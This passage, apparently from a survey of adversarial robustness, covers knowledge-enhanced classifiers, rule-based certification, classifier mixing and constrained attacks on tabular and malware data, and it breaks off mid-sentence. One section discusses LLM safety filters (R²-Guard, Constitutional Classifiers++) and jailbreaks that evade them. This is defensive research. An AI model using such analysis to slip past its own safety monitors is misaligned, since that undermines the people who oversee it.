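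KEMLP learns the weights that make the correct labels of its training examples most probable. An ordinary classifier that is almost always right on clean examples would get nearly all the weight. To prevent this, Gürel and colleagues flip its answer on a share of the training examples that matches the designer's guess about how often attacks will occur.

### How accuracy grows with the number of detectors

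Gürel and colleagues describe each detector by a truth rate α and a false rate ε. For a permissive detector, α is the probability that it fires when the label holds, and ε is the probability that it fires when the label does not hold. For a preventative detector, α is the probability that it is silent when the label does not hold, and ε is the probability that it is silent when the label holds. In the example above, α was 0.8 and ε was 0.1.

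Their simplest guarantee covers a uniform case with n detectors of each kind, or 2n in total. All detectors have the same α and the same ε, on clean and attacked inputs alike, and α is larger than ε. Errors are independent given the true label, and both labels are equally common. The ordinary classifier is right on every clean input and wrong on every attacked one, and the two kinds of input are equally frequent. Its answer is then worthless and gets a weight of zero, so the detectors decide by majority vote. The paper states that accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked inputs, is at least

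1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²).

With α − ε = 0.3, this gives about 0.83 for n = 10 and 0.995 for n = 30.

However, the proof contains a counting error. It uses an inequality whose exponent is −2t²/v², where t is the expected winning margin, n(α − ε), and v² is the number of votes. The proof sets v² to n, but there are 2n votes. The corrected bound is 1 − exp(−n(α − ε)²), which gives about 0.59 for n = 10 and 0.93 for n = 30.

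The published bound is false in some cases. With α = 0.65, ε = 0.35 and n = 30, an exact calculation shows that the majority is wrong on 0.59% of inputs, even if every tie counts as correct, but the published bound implies at most 0.45%. The qualitative result still holds, since the corrected bound also approaches 1 as n grows.

The independence assumption matters more than this error, because all the detectors may take the same image as input. If the same 60 detectors, each right 65% of the time, all respond to one cue, they are right or wrong together. The majority is then right only 65% of the time instead of about 99%, even though α and ε are unchanged. Similarly, if one perturbation fools most of the detectors at once on a tenth of attacked inputs, adding more detectors that share the weakness cannot raise robust accuracy above 90%.

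KEMLP's detectors all depend on GrabCut, a program that separates an object from its background. If GrabCut selects the wrong region, the shape detectors and the content detectors all get the wrong pixels.

The bound is also an average over the fixed distribution of attacked inputs on which α and ε were measured. An attacker who knows the system can choose different inputs. If α falls below ε on those inputs, adding detectors drives the accuracy on them towards zero, because the majority is usually wrong. A certified radius, by contrast, covers every change up to a given size to one particular image, whichever attack produces it.

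The theorem guarantees little for the system that Gürel and colleagues built, in which each sign has one permissive rule and one preventative rule. With n = 1, the corrected bound is only 63%, even if the detectors are perfect. A second theorem gives a condition that guarantees the pipeline will beat the ordinary classifier. In the uniform case with a difference of 0.3, that condition is first met at n = 35, or 70 detectors, so the support for KEMLP comes from its experiments.

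### KEMLP on road signs

The experiments used 12 types of German traffic sign, with 3,888 test images. Besides the ordinary classifier, the system had 18 auxiliary models that used the sign's border or the traced outlines of its contents.

For the physical attack, the researchers digitally pasted the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues (2017) onto 40 images of stop signs. The detectors raised robust accuracy from 5% to 87.5%, or from 2 images to 35, and clean accuracy stayed at 100%. A network trained on images with small adversarial rectangles pasted over them also resisted the stickers, with 90% robust accuracy and 95% clean accuracy without the detectors. Adding the detectors to that network raised both figures to 100%.

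The next table shows the results for attacks with an L-infinity limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Training of the ordinary classifier | Clean, alone | Clean, KEMLP | Attacked, alone | Attacked, KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.38% | 98.28% | 43.13% | 71.76% |
| Adversarial, limit 8 | 93.72% | 96.79% | 71.76% | 81.58% |
| Adversarial, limit 16 | 84.54% | 94.68% | 71.89% | 85.55% |

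A single network adversarially trained at the same limit had a robust accuracy of 71.76%, exactly the same as the standard network with the detectors, but its clean accuracy was about 4.6 points lower than KEMLP's. The detectors also recovered much of the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training.

These white-box attacks targeted only the ordinary classifier, so the 71.76% measures how well the detectors withstand a perturbation designed for a different network. Attackers usually calculate how a change to each pixel affects the output, but parts of KEMLP, such as GrabCut, do not allow this calculation. A stronger attack could approximate those parts and target all the components together, but Gürel and colleagues do not report one.

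One test of KEMLP attacked a substitute network trained to imitate the whole system's outputs. At the same perturbation limit, KEMLP's accuracy was 76.18%, higher than when the attack targeted the ordinary classifier. This is only weak evidence of robustness, since perturbations that fool the substitute may not carry over to KEMLP itself.

The choice of weights may also make the results look better than they would be in practice. The researchers tried 11 values for the assumed share of attacks and reported the best results, using 40% for the stickers, 80% for the white-box attacks and 20% for attacks through a substitute model. A designer has to choose one value before knowing which attack will come.

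### Passing certified bounds through the rules

A certificate for the whole pipeline needs no assumption about how often the detectors err together. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) obtain one in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* by first bounding how far a permitted change to the input can move each detector's probability, then calculating how far those movements can shift the final answer.

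The rules form a Markov logic network. Each assignment of true or false to all the statements, such as "this is a stop sign" and "this is red", has a score equal to the exponential of the total weight of the rules it satisfies. The probability of a statement is the total score of the assignments that make it true, divided by the total score of all assignments. A detector's probability p enters as a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), so without any rules the network returns p.

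Randomised smoothing bounds the detectors' outputs. If a detector's average probability over noisy copies of an input is p, changing the input by an L2 distance of C keeps that average between Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − C/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + C/σ).

Suppose the smoothed ordinary classifier gives a speed-limit sign a probability of 0.44 for "Stop", and a red detector gives it 0.004 for "red". A change of length σ can raise these to at most about 0.80 and 0.05. The ordinary classifier alone has no certificate at this size, because its probability for "Stop" may cross one half.

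We now add the rule that a stop sign is red, with weight ln 36. Writing p for the probability of "Stop" and r for the probability of "red", the score for "Stop" is p(36r + 1 − r), since the rule holds only if the sign is red. The score for "not Stop" is 36(1 − p), since the rule then always holds. The resulting probability of "Stop" rises with both p and r, so the worst case is p = 0.80 and r = 0.05. The scores are then 2.2 and 7.2, and the probability is at most 0.23. The pipeline therefore provably outputs "not Stop" under every change of length σ, including changes designed to fool both models at once.

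### Why exact certification is hard

The worst case is easy to find with one rule, but n statements have 2ⁿ possible assignments, and one rule can make an answer more likely while another makes it less likely. Yang and colleagues proved that checking robustness is at least as hard as computing the probabilities. For general Markov logic networks, computing them is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, for which no efficient algorithm is known.

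The proof adds an adjustable bonus to every assignment in which the final answer is yes. The output is most sensitive to small changes in the bonus when yes and no are equally likely. With a program that could answer questions about robustness, one could therefore use a series of guesses to find the bonus that balances the two answers, then calculate the original probability from it.

Yang and colleagues make the problem manageable by assuming that the network is small or simple enough for exact calculation. Even then, the worst case is hard to find because the output is a ratio, Z₁/Z₂, and each change in a detector affects both totals. Z₁ is the total score of the yes assignments, and Z₂ is the total score of all assignments.

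They maximise ln Z₁ and minimise ln Z₂ separately, although the two optima may occur at different detector movements. This can only overstate the worst case, so the bound is valid but may be loose. To tighten it, they add the same term, λᵢεᵢ, to both logarithms for each detector i, where εᵢ is that detector's movement. The added terms cancel whenever the movements agree. Every choice of the numbers λᵢ gives a valid bound, so one can try many choices and keep the lowest bound. If the movements are measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and each λᵢ is either at least 0 or at most −1, only the ends of each detector's range need checking.

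A single detector with no rules shows how much λ matters. Suppose its probability can range from 0.125 to 0.80. With λ = 0, the method combines the largest Z₁, which is 4, with the smallest Z₂, which is about 1.14. The resulting upper bound on the probability is 3.5, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. With λ = −1, the bound is exactly 0.80.

### PrimateNet with half the sensors attacked

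Yang and colleagues tested the method on PrimateNet, a set of ImageNet photographs of 18 kinds of primate. They trained 25 detectors, called sensors, one for each kind and one for each of 7 broader groups such as "great ape". The rules state which groups contain which animals and which groups exclude one another. An attacker who changes the prediction from "gorilla" to "siamang" must also counter the "great ape" sensor, because a siamang is a lesser ape.

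The table gives the certified accuracy of the yes-or-no predictions when the attacker can alter the inputs of a randomly chosen share of the sensors.

| σ | L2 change | Sensors attacked | With rules | Without rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 82.9% | 47.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 55.8% | 46.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% | 34.2% | 20.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 26.2% | 15.8% |

At σ = 0.5 and a change of 0.5, the benefit of the rules shrinks from 35 points to 9 as the share of sensors attacked grows from 10% to 50%. The rules also make some wrong answers certifiably stable. With half the sensors attacked, 64.0% of predictions were certified, but only 55.8% were both certified and correct. Without rules, every certified prediction was correct.

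The calculation treats the remaining sensors as unattacked, which would be reasonable if they had separate cameras that the attacker could not reach. In PrimateNet, all 25 sensors classify the same photograph, so altering it would change the input to all of them. The results with half the sensors attacked therefore do not certify the system against an ordinary image attack.

A second experiment did attack every sensor. Language models extracted share prices and the direction and size of the price change from news articles, and the rules required these to agree. When the attacker could lower the confidence in each top answer by 0.5, certified accuracy was 100% with the rules and 94.7% without them. These rules are unusually strong, because two prices determine both the direction and the size of the change. The attack changed the confidence values directly, so the result does not show how much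 an attacker would have to alter the text.

### Certifying the whole pipeline at once

*CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) requires neither the hard calculation nor unattacked sensors. It treats the detectors and the rules as one large classifier and applies randomised smoothing to that classifier's final output, so the certified radius also covers a perturbation that fools many detectors together.

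The system has to process many noisy copies of each input, so inference must be fast. CARE replaces exact inference with a graph neural network, which has a node for each detector's output and a connection for each logical relationship. Its running time is proportional to the number of rules. Training alternates between fitting this network to the probabilities that the rules imply and adjusting the rules' weights. A poor approximation may lower accuracy, but it cannot invalidate the certificate, because the certificate applies to the system with the approximation included.

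The gains in certified accuracy over the best earlier methods varied widely:

| Data | Permitted change | Best earlier method | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal photographs | L2 length 2.0 | 36.0% | 61.8% |
| Images of words | L2 length 0.5 | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| German road signs | L2 length 0.4 | 83.3% | 84.4% |
| PDF malware | 7 features | 22.6% | 54.5% |

The largest gain was for words, where the rules record which letter appears at each position in each known word, so a few legible letters can identify the whole word. The gain on road signs, the standard example for rules of this kind, was only about one percentage point.

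### Certified sets of labels

*COLEP* returns to passing bounds through the rules, but outputs a set of labels instead of one. It chooses the set by conformal prediction, so that the set contains the true label with a stated probability, such as 90%. The designer sets aside some labelled examples for calibration and scores how badly the true label fits each prediction. With 99 examples and a 90% target, the 90th smallest score becomes the threshold. For a new input, the system outputs every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

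An attack breaks this guarantee because altered inputs no longer resemble the calibration examples. *COLEP* therefore calibrates with the worst score that any permitted change could cause. To find that score, it smooths the detectors, which bounds how much an attack can change their outputs, and then passes those bounds through the rules. The rules are probabilistic circuits, which are networks of sums and products that compute exact probabilities in a single pass.

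The set contains the true label with a probability of at least 90%, averaged over inputs, whichever change within the limit the attacker makes to each input. This guarantee does not certify any individual image. A system could also satisfy it by outputting very large sets, so the size of the sets matters.

*COLEP* also tested an adaptive attack on the complete pipeline, which the KEMLP experiments did not include. Under perturbations with L2 norm up to 0.25, its prediction sets contained the true label more than 90% of the time on road signs, small photographs and animal pictures, while the rate for standard conformal prediction fell below 90%.

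The paper's example shows how weak a soft rule can be. The classifier gives an attacked speed-limit sign a probability of 0.9 for "Stop", but the octagon detector correctly outputs 0. If the rule that stop signs are octagonal has weight w, the corrected probability is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1eʷ). The weight used in the experiments, w = 1.5, lowers the probability only to 0.67. The weight would have to exceed 2.2 to bring it below 0.5.

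The result also depends heavily on how a system combines its rules. *COLEP* averages the results of separate circuits for shape, border colour and content. If "Stop" violates one such rule in each circuit, each gives it a probability of 0.67, so the average is also 0.67. A single Markov logic network containing the same three rules would multiply their effects and lower the probability to 0.09.

### Safety filters for language models

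*R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) applies the same approach to filters that check a language model's inputs and outputs. Existing filters estimate the probability of each kind of harmful content, such as self-harm or sexual content, without using the relationships between the categories. R²-Guard adds rules such as "instructions for self-harm imply self-harm" and "self-harm implies unsafe", and combines them with the detectors' probabilities to calculate the overall probability that the text is unsafe. In one example, the rules raised this probability from 0.48 to 0.63.

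The rules leading to "unsafe" are all permissive, so with positive weights they can raise the probability of "unsafe" but never lower it. An attacker who has fooled the overall detector must therefore also keep the related category detectors from firing. However, a false alarm in any category also makes the filter more likely to block harmless text.

The number of assignments again becomes a problem as categories are added. Twenty categories and the statement "unsafe" have about two million assignments. R²-Guard can group related categories into clusters and work through one cluster at a time, though this loses some precision. Four clusters of five categories, each with "unsafe" added, have 4 × 64 = 256 assignments. A designer can add a new category by editing the rules, without retraining the whole filter.

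Kang and Li report that R²-Guard outperformed LlamaGuard, a widely used filter from Meta, by 30.2% on a benchmark of toxic conversations and by 59.5% against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safety measures. The jailbreaks came from four existing attack methods. These results are experimental, and the concern about shared errors applies here too, because if a disguised request triggers none of the category detectors, the rules have no signal for correcting the answer.

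### Recent changes to the approach

The neural probabilistic circuits of Chen and Zhao (2025) use only the detected attributes and leave the ordinary classifier out of the vote, so the designer does not have to guess how often that classifier will be attacked. But the attributes must be detailed enough to identify every label, whereas KEMLP can fall back on the ordinary classifier when its detectors do not determine the label.

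Rules also cannot separate labels that satisfy them equally well. Yang and colleagues noted in 2020 that their rules may not distinguish a gorilla from a chimpanzee or an orangutan once an attacker has completely fooled the gorilla sensor, because all three are great apes. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* found the same weakness in 2026.

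## Limiting the weight of the ordinary classifier

The simplest way to use a robust feature is to add it to a network's inputs, train as usual and let training set its weight. This can fail completely, even if the feature is accurate and the attacker cannot change it. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for a simple model of the data. Chandrasekaran and colleagues later adapted that model for their example of many weak but protected features.

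### Why training can ignore a robust feature

The full model adds a robust feature x₁ to the d weak features of that example, which have mean ηy and variance 1. The label y is +1 or −1, and x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, a single weak feature predicts the label correctly only 51.6% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 does so more than 99.99% of the time.

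The attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.08. This is far too little to turn x₁ from 1 into −1, but enough to move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which makes the weak features look exactly like those of an example with the opposite label.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for p up to 0.975, ordinary training gives a support vector machine (a classifier that adds up weighted features) a clean accuracy above 99% but a robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training finds a classifier that uses only x₁, whose clean and robust accuracy are both p.

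Bayes' rule shows why ordinary training goes wrong. If p = 0.95, the robust feature x₁ multiplies the odds of a label by 19. The 10,000 weak features together typically multiply them by about e³², or 80 trillion. Even a classifier that combines the evidence ideally therefore follows the weak features whenever they conflict with x₁. These weights are right for clean data, which contain no sign that an attacker could reverse the weak features.

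*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) recommends relying on features that cause the label rather than on every feature that predicts it. That should help when conditions change, but an attacker may still be able to change how such a feature looks in an image.

### A cap on robust accuracy

A better training method cannot remove the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

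p/(1 − p) · δ.

With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the cap is 19 × 0.01, or 19%.

Of 1,000 clean examples, the robust feature is wrong on 50, and on those it conflicts with the weak features. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make only 10 errors, so it must follow the weak features in at least 40 of these 50 conflicts, or 80%.

The attacker then reverses the weak features on all 1,000 examples. On 950 of them, x₁ is right and the weak features point to the wrong label. These examples look exactly like the clean conflicts, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least 80% of the time and is right on at most 190. On the other 50, x₁ and the weak features both point to the wrong label. A classifier could get some of these right by predicting the opposite label, but each one it got right would add 19 errors on clean data.

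The cap rises to 76% at a clean accuracy of 96% and to 95% at a clean accuracy of 95%, which a classifier reaches using x₁ alone. More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the distribution itself.

The theorem covers every way of combining these features, including masking, classification in stages and weighted votes, as long as declining to give a label counts as an error. Adding a detector does not help, because an attacked example looks the same as a clean one on which the robust feature happens to be wrong. The designer has to decide whether the classifier follows the robust feature or the ordinary ones when they disagree, or find a more accurate robust feature. At 99% clean accuracy, raising the robust feature's accuracy p from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts the cap on robust accuracy from 19% to 99%.

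The result may be less extreme for real images, because the proof needs an attacker who can completely reverse all the remaining evidence. Still, Tsipras and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a linear classifier that told handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label. A classifier trained as usual on only a few of the most predictive pixels was more robust than an adversarially trained one.

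Chandrasekaran and colleagues avoid the cap by assuming that the attacker cannot change k of the weak features. They restate the cap by replacing p with p′, the accuracy of the average of those k features, but the restated cap is false for small k. With k = 1 and η = 0.04, it would be about 5% at 95% clean accuracy, yet a classifier that uses only x₁ has a robust accuracy of 95%. Their conclusion for large k holds anyway, because a classifier that uses only the protected features has accuracy p′ with or without an attack. The original theorem also holds, since it concerns a stronger attacker.

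### Bounding the ordinary model's influence

A designer can limit the ordinary model's influence on the result so that the robust part decides some cases where the two disagree. In a problem with two labels, +1 and −1, let r be the robust part's score, which is positive if it favours +1. Let m be the ordinary model's contribution, which always lies between −B and B. The system outputs the sign of r + m.

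If |r| > B, then r + m has the same sign as r for every possible m, so even an attacker with full control of the ordinary model cannot change the output. If |r| < B, that attacker can obtain either label. Provided that r itself does not change, the share of inputs protected from such an attacker is therefore the share with |r| > B. The robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which |r| > B and r has the correct sign.

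The argument needs no assumption about the ordinary model, because the designer can enforce the limit by replacing any score above B with B and any score below −B with −B. KEMLP limits the ordinary classifier's contribution by giving its vote a fixed weight.

In the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, a bound B on the ordinary model's contribution cannot produce a useful compromise. The robust feature's log-odds are always ±ln 19, or about ±2.94, so the ordinary model never changes the output if B is below 2.94 and can always override the feature if B is above it. A compromise requires a robust part that is more confident on some inputs than on others.

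Suppose that r has size 4 on 80% of inputs and size 1 on the other 20%. If these log-odds are accurate, the robust part is right on 98.2% of the first group and 73.1% of the second. The ordinary model is right on 99% of clean inputs in each group, and its contribution always has the maximum size, B.

| System | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust part alone | 93.2% | 93.2% |
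| B = 2 | 98.4% | 78.6% |
| B = 5 | 99.0% | 0% |

With B = 2, the ordinary model determines the prediction only in the second group. This raises clean accuracy in that group by 26 points but lowers robust accuracy from 73% to zero. If the robust part had classified only half of the group correctly, clean accuracy would have risen by 49 points and robust accuracy would have fallen by 50. Bounding the ordinary model's weight therefore works best if the robust part has low confidence mainly on the inputs it misclassifies.

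### Averaging the probabilities of two models

Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off*, apply such a bound to problems with any number of labels. They run an ordinary network g and a robust network h on the same input, and average their probabilities for each label i:

(1 − α) gᵢ + α hᵢ.

The weight α on the robust network is between 0 and 1. Neither network needs further training.

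Let y be the robust network's top label and i any other label. In the average, y leads i by

(1 − α)(g_y − gᵢ) + α(h_y − hᵢ).

The worst the ordinary network can do is to give i a probability of 1 and y a probability of 0, which makes the first term −(1 − α). The label y therefore stays on top whenever

h_y − hᵢ ≥ (1 − α)/α.

With α = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the robust network gives "Stop" 0.60 and "Yield" 0.30, its margin is 0.30. If an attacker then makes the ordinary network certain of "Yield", the weighted averages are 0.48 for "Stop" and 0.44 for "Yield", so the output is still "Stop". If the robust network instead gives "Stop" 0.55 and "Yield" 0.35, the margin is 0.20, which is below the threshold, and the same attack changes the output to "Yield", by 0.48 to 0.44.

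At α = 0.5 the threshold is 1, which the robust network reaches only if it assigns probability 1 to a single class, and below 0.5 there is no guarantee. The threshold cannot be lower without some assumption about the ordinary network, because if the robust network's margin is below it anywhere in the permitted region, an ordinary network that is wrong enough at that point changes the output.

The bound depends on averaging probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1. The raw scores that a network converts into probabilities have no upper limit, so one extreme score could outweigh all the others. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production safety filter for language models that averages raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 on a probe of the model's internal activations and 0.45 on an external classifier. In tests, combining a probe with a classifier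 stopped more jailbreaks than either did alone, but there is no proved limit on how far either one can move the combined score.

The same averaging works with a simple feature in place of the robust network. Suppose a colour extractor divides its probability equally among the n labels that match the colour. Each of these labels then gets at least α/n in the average, while a label outside the group gets at most 1 − α. If α is greater than n/(n + 1), an attack on the ordinary classifier cannot produce a label outside the group. For the nine US road signs, α must exceed 1/2 for the single blue sign, 2/3 for the two yellow signs and 3/4 for the three red ones.

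With α = 0.7, a confident ordinary classifier can overrule a reading of "red" but not a reading of "yellow". The classifier can therefore correct a wrong reading of "red", which masking never allows, but an attacker can also make it overrule a correct one.

### Certified radii for the average

The average keeps the robust network's label within a given radius of an input if the margin stays above the threshold throughout that radius. Bai and colleagues derive such a radius for two kinds of robust network.

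Suppose first that the robust network's probability for each label i can change by at most Lᵢ per unit of distance. The radius is then the smallest value, over all other labels i, of

(h_y − hᵢ − (1 − α)/α) / (L_y + Lᵢ).

This is the usual Lipschitz radius with the threshold subtracted from the margin. It holds for L2, L-infinity and similar distances, as long as the Lᵢ are computed for the same distance.

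For a network with randomised smoothing, the L2 radius is

(σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(α h_y) − Φ⁻¹(α h_y′ + 1 − α)),

where h_y and h_y′ are the smoothed probabilities of the top label and the runner-up. At α = 1 this is the formula of Cohen and colleagues.

Mixing can greatly reduce the radius. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, smoothing alone gives a radius of 0.19, but mixing with α = 0.8 reduces it to about 0.025. The formula also implies that, however confident the smoothed network is, the radius can never exceed σΦ⁻¹(α), which is 0.42 for these values of σ and α.

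Both certificates guarantee only that the system keeps the robust network's label, which may be wrong. Neither covers any input on which the ordinary network corrects the robust one, so certified accuracy drops abruptly as soon as the radius is above zero.

Bai and colleagues compared the certified accuracy of two systems on CIFAR-10. The first mixed a smoothed network with an ordinary network whose clean accuracy was 97.25%. The second was a smoothed network with less noise, and they chose α so that the mixture matched its clean accuracy. With radii computed from the Lipschitz formula, the mixture had higher certified accuracy at large radii and lower at small ones. The smoothing formula gives larger radii for both systems, and with it, the network with less noise could certify more images. For smoothed networks, reducing the noise therefore looks like a better way to gain clean accuracy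 than mixing. The radii are estimates, because the researchers put averages over 10,000 noisy copies directly into the formulas.

### Why mixing works better in attack experiments

Mixing did better with adversarially trained networks, which have no certificate. In the main experiment, an attack computed against the whole mixture could change each pixel value by up to 8 steps. As α passed 0.5, accuracy under this attack rose quickly from near zero to more than 30%, about two thirds of what the robust network achieved alone. Accuracy on clean images fell much more slowly as α increased. In three other pairings of networks, the mixture halved the robust network's error rate on clean images and kept 80% of its accuracy under attack.

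The bound is useful because the robust network was more confident when it was right on attacked images than when it was wrong on clean ones. Its margin averaged 0.77 (median 0.93) on attacked images it classified correctly, and 0.43 (median 0.38) on clean images it got wrong. An α of 0.52 sets the threshold at 0.92, which protects about half of the correct answers under attack while still letting the ordinary network correct most of the errors on clean images. However, these margins were measured under one particular attack, and another might push them lower.

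### Letting a network choose the weight

The best weight differs from input to input. The ordinary network is usually more accurate than the robust one on clean images. It can also be more accurate on attacked images, as it was on CIFAR-10 when an attack targeted the robust network almost exclusively. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, therefore train a third network, based on a detector of adversarial examples, to set α separately for each input.

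Some function α(x) provably makes the mixture right whenever either network is right. But the function used in the proof puts all the weight on the ordinary network exactly when that network's label is correct, so computing it requires knowing the true label. The proof also assumes that an attacker can't turn two clean examples with different labels into the same input. This assumption fails in the data model of Tsipras and colleagues, where no choice of α(x) can lift the cap.

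A variable weight also gives the attacker another target. If a change to the image lowers α, the system relies more on the ordinary network, which is easy to fool. The researchers included attacks designed to lower α, and found that the weighting network withstood the kinds of attack used in its training. On CIFAR-100, the system had a clean accuracy of 85.21%, ten points above every model then listed on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Its accuracy under a standard suite of strong attacks was 38.72%. A proof would require either a fixed α or a minimum value for α. With a minimum of 0.8, for example, the threshold of 0.25 applies again.

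### Reshaping the robust network's confidence

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) keeps α fixed and instead changes the confidence of the two networks. It replaces the ordinary network's probabilities with 1 for its top label and 0 for every other label. An ordinary network is often more confident in its wrong answers under attack than in its right answers on clean images, and this replacement removes that advantage.

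The method first rescales the robust network's raw scores for each image to mean 0 and variance 1. It then pushes low scores towards zero and raises the results to a power, which widens large margins and shrinks small ones. This almost never changes the top label. A search over 512 combinations selects the three numbers that control this reshaping, together with α. For CIFAR-100, the search requires that 98.5% of the robust network's correct answers under attack stay above the threshold, and then minimises the share of its errors on clean images that are above the threshold.

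The table shows how the error rates changed relative to the robust network alone.

| Data | Errors on clean images | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −28.5% | +4.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | −31.7% | +1.5% |
| ImageNet | −12.1% | +2.6% |

On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rose by 7.86 percentage points and robust accuracy fell by 0.87. With the same two networks, the trained weighting network raised clean accuracy by 9.99 points and lowered robust accuracy by 3.95. The researchers attacked the complete system with methods adapted to it, which gives stronger evidence than attacking only the ordinary classifier. The results still do not certify robustness, because the search relies on margins found by attacking the robust network before the reshaping.

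### Selecting one model for each input

When the ordinary network always gives a vote of 1 to a single label, the averaged system outputs that label unless the robust network scores its own top label at least (1 − α)/α higher, in which case the system outputs the robust network's label. The robust network's margin therefore determines both which network's label is output and what the robust network's label is, so a certificate for that margin covers both.

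Other systems have a separate selector that sends each input to either a robust model or an ordinary one. *Certify or Predict* (Müller et al., 2021) uses this design, in which the selector itself must be certified. The minimum rule for a root and a leaf applies, with the selector as the root.

If the selector provably keeps choosing the robust model on 70% of inputs, and the robust model is provably right on 90% of those, the guaranteed robust accuracy is 63%. The other 30% may raise clean accuracy, but they add nothing to the guarantee unless the ordinary model has its own certificate.

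## Malware and tabular records: fields the attacker cannot alter or can only add to

Limiting the size of an attacker's changes makes less sense for malware than for images. A heavily altered picture of a stop sign may no longer look like one, but a malicious program only has to keep working, and nobody inspects it byte by byte before running it. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, point out that inserting many instructions that do nothing is a large change that doesn't affect a program's behaviour, while deleting one JavaScript tag is a tiny change that may disable it.

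Tabular records, such as loan applications and card payments, fit a distance limit badly for another reason. Different people and institutions control different fields, so a borrower can misstate an income but cannot edit a credit bureau's files. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) also counts a platform's internal risk scores and an account's history among the fields a fraudster cannot freely change.

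### Restrictions on fields instead of distances

A threat model for such data describes what the attacker can do to each field. The restrictions are mainly of four kinds:

| Restriction | Example |
|---|---|
| The field is fixed | A borrower's record at a credit bureau |
| The field can only grow | The list of library functions that a program imports |
| The field is costly to change | A reputation score based on how many computers have run a program |
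| The field depends on others | A loan's monthly instalment, which follows from the amount, interest rate and term |

A fixed field is a robust feature because the attacker has no access to its source. A field that can only grow isn't a robust feature, since the attacker can change its value, but knowing that the value can only increase is enough for a different guarantee.

Fields that are hard to alter make an attack more difficult without ruling it out, and social networks have many of them. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) describes a Facebook system that looks for scammers, spammers, fake accounts and compromised accounts among those that have already passed rule-based checks. The system extracts features for every node in the social graph, condenses them with a neural network, and passes the result to a separate classifier for each kind of abuse. An account's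 owner can rewrite a profile in minutes, but features that depend on the account's connections would be harder to change, because other people would have to accept friend requests or the attacker would have to run a network of accounts.

Dependencies between fields restrict the attacker because a change to one field may require changes to others. For example, a loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14. If an attacker lowers the amount to $9,000 without also lowering the instalment to $298.93, the lender's software can reject the record as inconsistent without running a classifier.

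Tests that ignore such rules can make a classifier look much safer than it is, because a real attacker would follow the rules from the start. Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network that predicts loan defaults. When they ran an unconstrained attack and then discarded the invalid records, an average of 3.7 altered records were both valid and misclassified. When the attack itself kept the records valid and left alone the fields that a borrower cannot change, the number rose to 2,832.3, with the same limit on the size of the change.

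Their results for online payments were different. Keeping the records valid during the attack again made more attacks succeed, but freezing the fields outside the attacker's control suppressed these successes, so the fixed fields did protect the network.

Constraints need not make an attack much slower. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, produced invalid values in a category field, while a constrained version produced valid ones and took only slightly longer. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes another attack, CaFA, which also considers how much effort the changes require. CaFA first alters a record freely, then adjusts it to satisfy rules mined from the database.

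The benchmarks measure different things. TabularBench ranks neural networks for tabular data and supplies constraints and attacks. Zeng and colleagues consider it the closest general-purpose predecessor to their own benchmark. FraudBench adds the tree-based models that are common in fraud detection. *TabAttackBench* (2025) scores attacks by their success rate and by how inconspicuous their changes are. Inconspicuousness matters most when a person reviews the records.

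### Parts that a malicious PDF needs

Tong and colleagues looked in malicious PDF files for features that an attacker cannot change without breaking the attack. They call these conserved features.

A PDF consists of objects arranged roughly as a tree, and a path such as /OpenAction/JS leads to an object containing a script that runs when the file opens. A detector called SL2013 records whether each of 6,087 common paths is present. Its successor, Hidost, merges paths with similar meanings and uses 961 features.

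To find the conserved features of a malicious file, a program deletes each object in turn and opens the resulting file in a sandbox, an isolated system that monitors for malicious behaviour. If the behaviour continues, the object is not essential to it. If it stops, the program replaces the object with one from a harmless file and tests the file again. The object's path counts as conserved only if both deletion and replacement stop the attack.

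Different files need different objects, so the researchers merged the results. They dropped a path if the files that worked without it outnumbered those that needed it by at least three to one. Eight paths remained for SL2013, including /Pages, /OpenAction and several that lead to JavaScript. Some malicious files can therefore lose a "conserved" feature and still work, so the list is a useful approximation but does not support a proof.

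Statistical selection would not have found the same features. When the researchers limited a linear classifier to eight paths, it included only three of the conserved ones, and it did not include all eight until it used 510 paths. Some features predict malware well only because attackers are careless. Many malicious PDFs lack an author's name, for example, but an attacker can easily add one.

The conserved features then served as constraints in adversarial training. In each round, a simulated attacker alters the features x of a malicious file, which start at x_M, to minimise

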